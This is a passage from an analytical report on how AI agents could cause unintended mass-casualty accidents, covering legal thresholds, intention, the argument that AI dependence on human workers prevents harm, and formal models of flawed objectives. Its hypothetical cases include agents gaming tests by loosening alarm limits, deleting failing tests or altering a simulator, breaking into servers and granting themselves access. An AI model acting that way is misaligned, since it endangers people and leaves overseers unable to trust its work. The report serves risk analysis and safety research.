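# Unintended mass-casualty accidents caused by AI agents

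## What counts as an unintended mass-casualty event

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a machine, with little human direction at each step. An unintended mass-casualty event is a disaster in which the actions of such agents kill many people, although no AI sought those deaths as a goal or as a means to one. Much of the argument about deadly AI is instead about people using AI as a weapon, or about takeover, in which AI systems deliberately gain lasting control over humanity against its will. An accident can happen without either. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AI failures would do more damage as machine learning entered power plants, hospitals and weapons platforms. A common reassurance about takeover,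 the dependence argument, is that an AI that needs human workers has reason not to kill them, but this does not cover accidents.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues goals different from the ones people intended. Those goals need not be grand or hostile. In reward hacking, a modest form of misalignment, an AI scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on in a way its designers did not want. For example, a programming agent that has to make a set of tests pass might delete the tests that fail. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Takeover would be power-seeking at the largest scale, but an agent that gives itself administrator rights to finish a job sooner also seeks power on a small scale, and that can be enough to start an accident.

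### Why more than 50 deaths

A mass-casualty event here means one event, or one connected chain of events, that kills more than 50 people. The number comes from legislation. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places duties on the developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and turns on the term "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

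- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition nearly word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's threshold already binds developers.

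The figure of 50 is a recent convention. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, set the threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the amendments that lowered this threshold when they aligned the act with California's. Researchers often use "catastrophe" for something far larger. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. That is seven orders of magnitude more than 50, so for anything much above the threshold, it is safer to give the number than to call the event catastrophic.

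The working definition keeps the legal number but drops the list of conduct, because the list is a poor fit for accidents. Suppose an agent makes an error at a chemical plant and kills 200 people while doing the job its operator gave it, without attacking a computer or evading anyone's control. A human who did the same might be charged with manslaughter or negligent homicide, and neither offence is on the list. The list does cover murder, which in both states includes some killings done with extreme indifference to life. New York's first version would have covered more of these cases, because it included any crime in the penal law that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The working definition also leaves out injuries and property damage, and it counts a chain of events as well as a single incident.

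### Three grades of intention

Deaths caused by an AI agent are unintended if the agent did not foresee them, meaning that nothing in its plan or predictions represented a serious chance that people would die. They are also unintended if the agent foresaw them but disregarded them and went ahead for the sake of something else. Deaths are intended if the agent chose them as a means, so that its plan worked only if people died, or if killing was the goal itself, a case that is rarer in serious discussion.

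Deaths were not part of an agent's plan if it would still have achieved its goal had everyone survived by luck. This is true even if the deaths were very likely.

Criminal lawyers make finer distinctions than this. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, lists five grades: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect), negligence (a risk the person should have known about) and accident (a risk the person could not have been expected to know about). Negligence and accident cover deaths the AI agent did not foresee, while recklessness and oblique intent cover deaths it foresaw and disregarded.

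The legal doctrine of oblique intent fits this definition awkwardly, since some courts let a jury treat a virtually certain side effect as intended. Suppose an agent floods a valley to meet an electricity target, having predicted that the village there will drown. The agent looks like a murderer under such a rule, but this report counts the deaths as unintended because the agent has no use for them. An equally cheap plan that spared the village would have served it just as well. Like any reckless agent, it gives too little weight to a risk of harm it could foresee, though its fault is more extreme.

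Words like "foresee" also need care when applied to a machine. Investigators can read an agent's written plans and action logs, but the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the act, so the grade for a real event may stay uncertain.

### Four test cases

Suppose an AI agent runs the control room of a chemical plant, and its operator scores it on the number of outages each month. Most outages begin when an alarm triggers a shutdown, so the agent loosens the alarm limits, a form of reward hacking, and the count drops. Some months later, the pressure in a tank rises past the old limit, nothing shuts down, and 80 people die. If the agent treated the limits as mere settings, it did not foresee the deaths. If it wrote in its notes that the limits protect workers but a leak is unlikely, it disregarded the risk. Either way, the deaths were unintended, because the outage count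 would have fallen just as much if nobody had been hurt.

A mass-casualty event can be unintended even if the agent deliberately did something wrong. Suppose an agent needs a file from another company's server, breaks in to get it, and sets off a fault that spreads through connected networks to a group of hospitals. Wards lose their records and monitoring, and over two weeks more than 50 patients die who would otherwise have lived. The agent meant to break in, which was a small act of power-seeking, but the deaths did not serve its goal. The event counts as unintended because the classification depends on whether the agent intended the deaths. SB 53 clearly covers this case, since its list includes cyberattacks with no human oversight.

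When many agents are involved, the question becomes whose intention matters. Suppose the purchasing agents of several hundred hospitals read the same forecast of a drug shortage, and each orders three months' supply. Each order is prudent on its own, but together they empty the wholesalers, and patients die at the hospitals that ordered last. No single agent's order killed 50 people, and perhaps no agent foresaw any deaths. The total crosses the threshold only because the definition includes connected chains of events. The grade can also vary within one disaster. An agent that predicted the others would hoard, and ordered early for that reason, disregarded a risk that the rest had missed.

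The military adviser is the hardest of the four cases. An agent on a general's staff recommends a strike on an enemy barracks because it predicts that the enemy will then back down. The general approves the strike, the enemy retaliates, and the war that follows kills 100,000 people. The deaths of the soldiers in the barracks are excluded because they were an intended means to an end. The deaths in the war were unintended and count towards the total, since the plan was to avoid a war.

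The strike also required a human to act on the agent's advice. New York's first version counted harm done by an intervening person against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented it. The "substantial factor" condition seems the right one to borrow. If the general would have struck anyway, the agent did not cause the war. The two current definitions probably wouldn't cover the case at all if the general were American, since both exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

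### Misuse, accident and structure

This report excludes cases where people use AI in order to kill, even if an agent carries out most of the attack, because those deaths are intended. The likelihood of such attacks depends on how many people want to commit them and what help they can get, and the natural remedies are deterrence and limits on access. We can learn little from this about disasters that everyone involved would have wanted to avoid. The exclusion removes most of what SB 53 lists under help with weapons.

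The definition also follows the division between misuse and accident risks, which was already standard when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described it. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, and accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories consider only the last step before the harm, the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and so miss the incentives that made the harm likely. Their example was Europe's railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war, although nobody misused the railways and they did not malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe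 called their approach the structural perspective and compared it to studying avalanches, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

An accident can have structural causes, because structure is a way of looking at events rather than a third category of them, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 is the usual example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car detected the victim in time for emergency braking, although commentators at first blamed its vision. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

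Cases like this make some people dislike the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the word absolves the people who build and deploy a technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) To him, the word suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, and he wrote in the discussion below the post that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

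Most of the replies disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that he associates industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more as though no one in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes added the example of Three Mile Island, which a presidential commission called an accident while assigning plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road-safety specialists are giving up the word for roughly Krueger's reason. Rob Bensinger objected that "accident" sounds minor, but he also doubted the suggested substitute, "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

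Krueger agreed that Shah had a point, but worried that talk of accidents suggests the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives push all of them towards less care. Byrnes kept the term "accident" but stopped dividing all AI risks into accidents and misuse, because some outcomes are neither as he defines them. His example is a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity is wiped out in the crossfire, even though each AI does what its generals want and neither side need be a villain.

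I think the replies are right about usage, but Krueger's point about incentives still stands. He said during the exchange that "unintentional" would probably be the better term in most cases, and this report uses "unintended" for the same purpose. It means that the agent did not intend the deaths, and it leaves open how much blame falls on the people who built the agent, deployed it or failed to regulate it.

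### Whether it has happened yet

No one appears to have publicly attributed a mass-casualty event to an AI agent as of October 2026. Agents broke into outside organisations' systems that year, but no deaths were reported. By September 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, held over 1,000 cases in which AI systems of all kinds had caused or nearly caused harm. Grey and Segerie class these as individual and local harms, such as car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a near precedent from older automation, killed 346 people after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings, but that software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent.

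The negative finding deserves some caution because official reporting has barely begun. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is not due before January 2027, and New York's is not due before January 2028. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public-records laws. A disaster that killed more than 50 people would be hard to hide, but an agent's part in it might be much easier to miss, for example if the agent had changed a setting months earlier.

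Even a record with no such events would provide little information about the risk. If they occurred at random and at a constant rate, two years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5 a year (3 divided by the number of years). The rate is surely not constant while agents gain new abilities and access. The evidence must therefore be indirect. It consists of arguments and formal models, experiments on agents, incidents with real agents, expert estimates, and the record of accidents in laboratories, networks and nuclear crises.

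## Why an AI's dependence on human workers does not prevent accidents

AI models run on hardware that people power, repair and replace. The dependence argument concludes that an AI which cares about its own future therefore has reason to keep those people alive. The research group AI Impacts made a careful version of this argument in a blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy). The post answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who suggested in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, because the AI would probably fail soon afterwards if everyone died tomorrow. Killing everyone would therefore be a poor way to gain lasting power.

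### The premises and the objections

AI Impacts starts with AI's dependence on hardware. Datacentres draw electricity from a grid full of parts that break, and someone has to make the replacements. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, last about five to seven years. Their supply chain is one of the most complicated in history, with steps scattered across the world and only a few key companies at each.

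People do this work, and an AI could not take it over just by reading the manuals. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. The remaining premise is that the AI has long-term goals and cannot pursue them without power or chips. Killing the people who supply both would therefore defeat the AI's goals, whatever they are.

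*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* makes much the same case, based on experience supporting Google's datacentre hardware. Computers break all the time, and most people, including most in technology, never see the constant repairs.

A sufficiently capable AI might learn to do all of this itself, but AI Impacts thinks it would have to test every skill before relying on it, or else risk its future on abilities it had never tried. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. The AI could run the tests first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It might instead coerce or persuade the skilled workers to help until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks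 this is harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, and they are spread around the world.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that the scenario people fear already assumes an AI with long-term goals, and the AI must survive to pursue them. The dependence argument doesn't apply to an AI without such goals, but that AI also has much less reason to seize control.

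Commenters disputed parts of this argument. One thought that an AI able to kill all humans in an instant would already have made itself independent of them. Another expected an expansionist AI to keep some humans around, perhaps for generations, as the easiest way to become self-sufficient. A commenter on the datacentre post argued that an AI could make its existing hardware last a decade by keeping many spare drives. The commenter added that fans, disks and capacitors tend to fail before the silicon, which is the hardest part to make. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had told the post's author that the argument seemed good against "suddenly killing humans" but not against gradually automating them away.

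Ngo's verdict seems about right for deliberate killing, but AI Impacts' answer to the last objection does not work for accidents. The answer is that an AI without long-term goals has little motive for takeover, so it hardly matters that dependence fails to restrain it. An AI can cause an accident without any such motive. The chemical-plant agent that loosens its alarm limits to improve this month's outage count may have no aims beyond this month. If so, its dependence on human workers gives it no reason to be careful and does not make the tank any safer.

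### How long AI will need human workers

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the point at which AI would stop depending on human workers. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need constant maintenance to survive, and growing would also require mining, chip-making, construction and eventually new science. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

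Self-sufficiency depends on what people have actually handed over to machines, so an AI that could run a power station does not count as self-sufficient if people still run the power stations. Cotra expects the gap between AIs being able to do the work and actually doing it to last a couple of years at most within the AI industry, because companies will race to automate their own work. She thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing every last person, but not to take over, since they might control the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

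Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disputes the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*. His median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. His main evidence is the slow spread of machines that already work. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots carried lunches across a university campus, and the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are a harder case, because they need dexterous hands, long battery life and cheap repairs. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion humanoid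 robots.

Cotra is inclined to think that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and she expects general-purpose robotics to improve meaningfully in the next couple of years. She also thinks a stranger path is possible, in which very capable AIs direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines instead of humanoid robots.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects later systems to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

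The dispute most relevant to accidents is over how many human workers AIs would need. Cotra asked whether future AIs might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do the odd jobs that machines cannot. Lee thought they would need more, because people would still have to climb telephone poles, crawl through ducts and work on site at essential suppliers, such as a mine in Chile. He first suggested tens of millions, but later said he did not know whether the figure was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She would like to see a detailed count, but nobody seems to have done one.

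Dependence offers some protection against one kind of unintended death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots have become the main producers and consumers, land earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most people starve although no one set out to kill them. An economy that still ran on human labour would suffer if its workers starved, so this scenario can't happen until machines can run the economy without people, whenever that is. But a chemical leak could kill people before then. AIs depend on people almost completely today, so if dependence prevented accidents, it should already be doing so.

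### Where the argument needs a choice

Dependence can only affect what an AI does through the AI's decisions. Suppose an act would bring an agent a gain G but might cause a disaster that kills workers it needs, at a cost to the agent of L. If the agent believes that the disaster has probability p, and it weighs costs and benefits consistently, it refrains when

p × L > G

and otherwise goes ahead. Take a gain of 1 and a loss of 10,000. The agent refrains whenever it believes the probability is above 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. That looks like a cautious agent, yet it can still cause a disaster in several ways.

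An AI agent may misjudge the probability of an accident. Suppose it would lose 10,000 units of value in an accident, and it estimates the probability at 0.00001 when it is actually 0.01. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.1 instead of 100, and proceeds because 0.1 is well below the gain.

People have made errors as large as a factor of a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Estimates for the main engines alone varied nearly as much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management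 at 1 in 100,000.

An agent corrects such errors slowly through experience when the probabilities are small. It would need about 30,000 repetitions without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk per repetition was below 0.0001. It will rarely have that many, and the conditions will rarely stay the same for so long.

The agent may also judge the risk correctly but ignore the loss. If its task ends on Friday and nothing later affects its score, it has no reason to avoid a shortage of engineers next year. A less extreme agent might halve the weight of a loss for each year of delay. If the missing workers would hurt it only after five years, when its chips wear out, the weight of the loss falls from 10,000 to about 310. The agent will then tolerate a risk of up to 0.0032, 32 times what it would accept if the loss were immediate. Experiments with current agents provide evidence that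 they both misjudge and disregard risks.

Suppose the agent has correct beliefs and cares about the whole future. An act with a 0.00005 chance of disaster has an expected loss of 0.5 against a gain of 1, so the agent should take it. After 1,000 such acts, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^1,000, or about 5%. The agent has still made no mistake, because the acts gain 1,000 in total against an expected loss of about 500.

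For an agent with correct beliefs, the expected number of disasters is at most its total gain divided by the loss from one disaster. If each act gains 1 and a disaster loses 10,000, the limit for 1,000 acts is 0.1. Lowering it to 0.001 would take a loss of a million, and no finite loss brings it to zero. AI Impacts thought an AI would be unwilling to gamble its future on untested skills, but this agent takes that gamble every time it acts, because it acts whenever the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. A flat rule against certain acts, such as changing alarm limits, would avoid this trade-off, but the protection would then come from the rule rather than from the agent's need for workers.

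A commenter on the AI Impacts post was looking for a "nuclear meltdown rather than nuclear war" and asked what the weakest system able to cause great harm would be like. Their example was an agent that play-acts an evil AI and seizes computing, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is available to do it. The commenter argued that some AIs may be capable enough to do harm but not capable enough to avoid damaging their own interests, and that these may arrive sooner than AIs that could win a conflict. Dependence on human workers is a weak safeguard against such systems because it only works if the AI is competent enough to protect its own interests.

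### Which deaths would cost an AI anything

The loss of 10,000 people stood for the loss of the whole workforce that the AI needs, but most mass-casualty events would kill far fewer of those workers. In the debate, Cotra asked how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

If her "tens of millions" of necessary workers means 30 million out of about 8 billion people, a disaster that killed a million people at random would be expected to kill about 3,750 of these workers, or one in every 8,000 of them. A disaster that killed 50 people at random would most likely kill none of them.

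If the agent's loss is proportional to the share of the workforce that dies, and losing the whole workforce is a loss of 10,000, then a million deaths, or about one in 8,000 people, is a loss of 1.25. With a gain of 1, the agent would refrain only if it thought the disaster was more than 80% likely. Below 800,000 deaths, the loss is smaller than the gain, so the agent would go ahead even if it were certain that people would die. A larger estimate of the necessary workforce does not change this, because random deaths remove the same share of any group.

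The proportional rule is crude, and deaths are not random. The few thousand people who know how to run the most advanced chip factories live close together, and losing them could hurt an AI more than losing a million people elsewhere. Supply chains can also break suddenly after absorbing smaller losses. But employers replace workers they lose, and a small loss may hardly affect industries with spare capacity. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people without halting the world's datacentres or chip factories.

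Needing human labour gives an AI agent a reason not to kill billions of people, and perhaps not to kill tens of millions, but almost no reason not to kill a few hundred. The agent might still avoid killing 50 people because its operator would shut it down afterwards. That could be a strong reason, but it comes from the threat of punishment rather than the need for labour, and it works only if the agent expects investigators to trace the deaths back to it.

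### Whether a dependent AI would guard against accidents

Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that an AI that needs people should want to prevent all disasters, including those that other AIs might cause. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that killing everyone becomes much harder once there are equally intelligent AIs whose goals would suffer, even indirectly, from human deaths, and that some of them would actively defend people. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* says more bluntly that "only suicidal AIs" would try to kill everyone and that most other AIs would fight them.

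This is the best reply available, and part of it is sound. An AI that understood how much it relied on people would have some reason to be careful, and a strong reason to avoid the largest accidents. Enough such AIs might make very large accidents rarer. But both posts imagine an enemy with a plan that other AIs could discover and resist. In an accident, every agent involved may be doing its job and want nobody to get hurt.

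An AI that wants to keep its human workers alive must still foresee an accident to prevent it. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an essay in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, argues that living organisms, wars and elections are so complex that nobody, however intelligent, will fully understand or control them. Even a superhuman AI would at some point have to run experiments in the real world, which are slow and often go wrong. The essay uses this to cast doubt on AI takeover, since an AI that cannot predict a war cannot count on winning one. If Lee is right about the limits of prediction, an AI also cannot count on avoiding a war, and will find it harder to see which of its ordinary acts will end in disaster.

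Even an AI that foresees a disaster may be unable to stop it. An agent at one chemical plant can restore the alarm limits it changed there, but it has no access to the plant next door, where another company's agent has made the same change. It could send a warning if it knew about the other plant's change. To do more, it would need authority over other companies' systems, and an agent that sought such authority would be seeking power, even if its purpose was to protect people. Granting that authority would create a new danger, because one agent's mistake could then affect every plant it was meant to protect.

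Self-interest also fails to make a group of dependent AIs cautious enough. Suppose the 1,000 acts in the earlier example, each with a 0.00005 chance of disaster, are divided among 1,000 different agents. Each agent expects to gain 1 and lose 0.5 from its own act, so each proceeds. But because all of them rely on the same workers, each act imposes an expected loss of 0.5 on every agent, or 500 in total. If the agents could make a binding agreement, they would forbid any such act with a risk above one in ten million. Without one, each agent keeps the whole gain from its act and bears only a thousandth of the expected loss. Overfishing happens for the same reason, even though fishing fleets depend on fish.

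Even agents that cared only about the common good would act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N members takes it is

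1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, a step has a true value of −1, and the errors in each agent's estimate of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly takes the step about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The most optimistic agent decides for the whole group, even though no agent is selfish or biased.

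As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues also proposed that each agent require a higher estimated value before acting, with the threshold rising with the number of others who could take the same step. To set the threshold, an agent has to realise that it is in such a situation and know roughly how many others there are, but agents working for different companies may have no way of knowing this. The formula also assumes that agents' errors are independent. Copies of one model may share their errors, which would make it less likely that any of them goes wrong, but an error would then affect many copies at once.

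People depend on one another, and on land and machines, and they still have accidents. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of agricultural land. Austin made his living from pasture, so he had good reason to protect it, but he did not foresee what the rabbits would do.

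People are much better at avoiding accidents where they have turned their shared interest in safety into inspections, licences and independent investigations, as in commercial aviation. These institutions exist because wanting to avoid accidents was not enough. NASA's managers needed their astronauts and shuttles, and they held a formal review before every flight, but Feynman found that the reviews had gradually become less strict. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The seals were not designed to erode, but officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. In one case the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three.

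## Theories of how capable systems cause disasters nobody seeks

An AI that needs human workers can still cause accidents, and there are several theories of how. One recent mathematical model starts with an AI that pursues a flawed objective too well. Sociologists and safety engineers have an older explanation, in which the parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody can follow in time. Others point to organisations that get used to warning signs, as NASA did with its eroded seals. These theories differ on which agents are dangerous and which precautions help.

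### A flawed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who cannot write down everything that makes an outcome good. A true reward function represents the designer's real preferences by scoring each possible outcome between −1 and 1. The agent instead maximises a proxy reward, an approximation that the designer might build from hand-written rules or from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Both functions score only outcomes, so how the agent reaches an outcome does not affect its reward.

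In the main example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, as the chemical-plant agent did with its alarm limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

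An agent judged by the number of power outages might loosen the thresholds that trigger shutdowns on the grid. If this prevents 100 short shutdowns and causes one national blackout, the number of outages still falls by 99. An agent that understood the grid perfectly would make this change only if the count ignored the size of outages. Any deaths in the blackout would be unintended.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as average true reward below a safety threshold, which lies between two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average true reward that an agent could get from a policy (a complete rule for how to act) chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For the grid, this is roughly what the present human managers achieve, because an agent acting at random would change almost nothing. The second is the true reward that results when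 a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective. This is usually near zero, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

Random behaviour is safe in this model because doing great harm takes skill. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays there, and a random coding agent would be very unlikely to write a change that the utility's engineers would accept. The result is also partly assumed, because the safety threshold can never be higher than the contemporary value. This assumption suits agents whose work people check before it takes effect. It suits an agent with direct control of the valves at a chlorine plant much less well, because a random command there could kill someone.

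### How much a designer would have to specify

The theorem also uses a quantity called attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows how the world works could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. An exact outcome, such as one particular record of every sensor reading on the grid next year, has very low attainability.

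Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing what the agent can attain reveals nothing about which outcomes are good. If the agent's average performance is at or above the safety threshold, then

I(R; P) ≥ (1/a) × D(V ‖ b)

Here I(R; P) is the number of bits of information that the proxy reward P carries about the true reward R, and the designer must supply at least that many. The highest attainability of any outcome is a, and V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward under an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far V is from b:

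D(V ‖ b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

Roughly speaking, D reflects the information needed to pick out one good outcome, and 1/a is the number of good outcomes the designer has to pick out, because the agent won't be able to reach most of them. If the designer supplies fewer bits than the bound, the agent will perform below the threshold.

If the attainability is 0.000001, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photographs. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices, which a large company could afford.

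Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive, but they are considering much more extreme values. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is good, identifying a good one takes fewer than seven bits. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

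The bound would also rise if attainability were much lower. This is realistic for exact outcomes, since no agent could make next year's readings match one record digit for digit. But the theorem treats the rewards of all outcomes as independent, even though two records that differ by one digit are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups. It treats all outcomes in a group as equally good and only the rewards of different groups as independent. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are.

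They argue that grouping outcomes changes little, but for environments without randomness, they assume that an agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none. This assumption seems wrong for broad groups. "The grid runs all year without a long blackout" covers a vast number of possible records, and a capable agent could nearly always attain at least one of them. If even one group has an attainability of 0.9, the bound in the example drops to 2.6 bits. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think a safe objective is hard to write, though this doesn't show that writing one is easy.

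### Perfect optimisers, fixed objectives and rare disasters

The agent in the model knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Present agents fall far short of this. In experiments, their errors grow less consistent on long tasks, whereas a perfect optimiser would err in the same direction every time. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything during use, and they leave open the question of when it would be safe.

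The model also assumes that designers set the proxy reward before the agent learns about the world and do not change it afterward. A real utility could correct the objective once its engineers noticed the loosened thresholds. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a known failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They recommend learning people's preferences continuously. Engineers would also have to notice the problem in time, which is harder if the agent has altered the simulator.

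Limiting the agent's capability helps because a poor objective is a better guide to small changes than to extreme ones. Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then comes under gradually increasing pressure to score well on the proxy. Even if the proxy is mostly noise with a trace of the true reward, it will at first steer the agent in the right direction, because the noise cancels out on average. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: provided some of the starting policies turn out better than others, a suitable proxy and level of pressure will beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designer supplies. Developers do something similar when they keep a trained model close to its original version. The proof shows that a good level of pressure exists, but not how to find it or how much it would improve the outcome.

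The safety threshold applies to an agent's average performance, so an agent can meet it and still cause a rare mass-casualty accident. An agent that scores 0.9 in 99 runs out of 100 and −1 in the other averages 0.88, well above a threshold of 0.5. It would count as safe under the model even if the bad run killed thousands of people. The theorem also does not distinguish takeovers from accidents. Poor performance counts the same whether the agent disabled its operators to protect its proxy reward or let the grid fail as a side effect.

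The model predicts that if a developer makes an agent more capable but keeps the same flawed objective, results will improve for a while and then become much worse. Researchers could test this. Perrow's theory predicts accidents even when every objective is sound.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow analysed the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania. He generalised from the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

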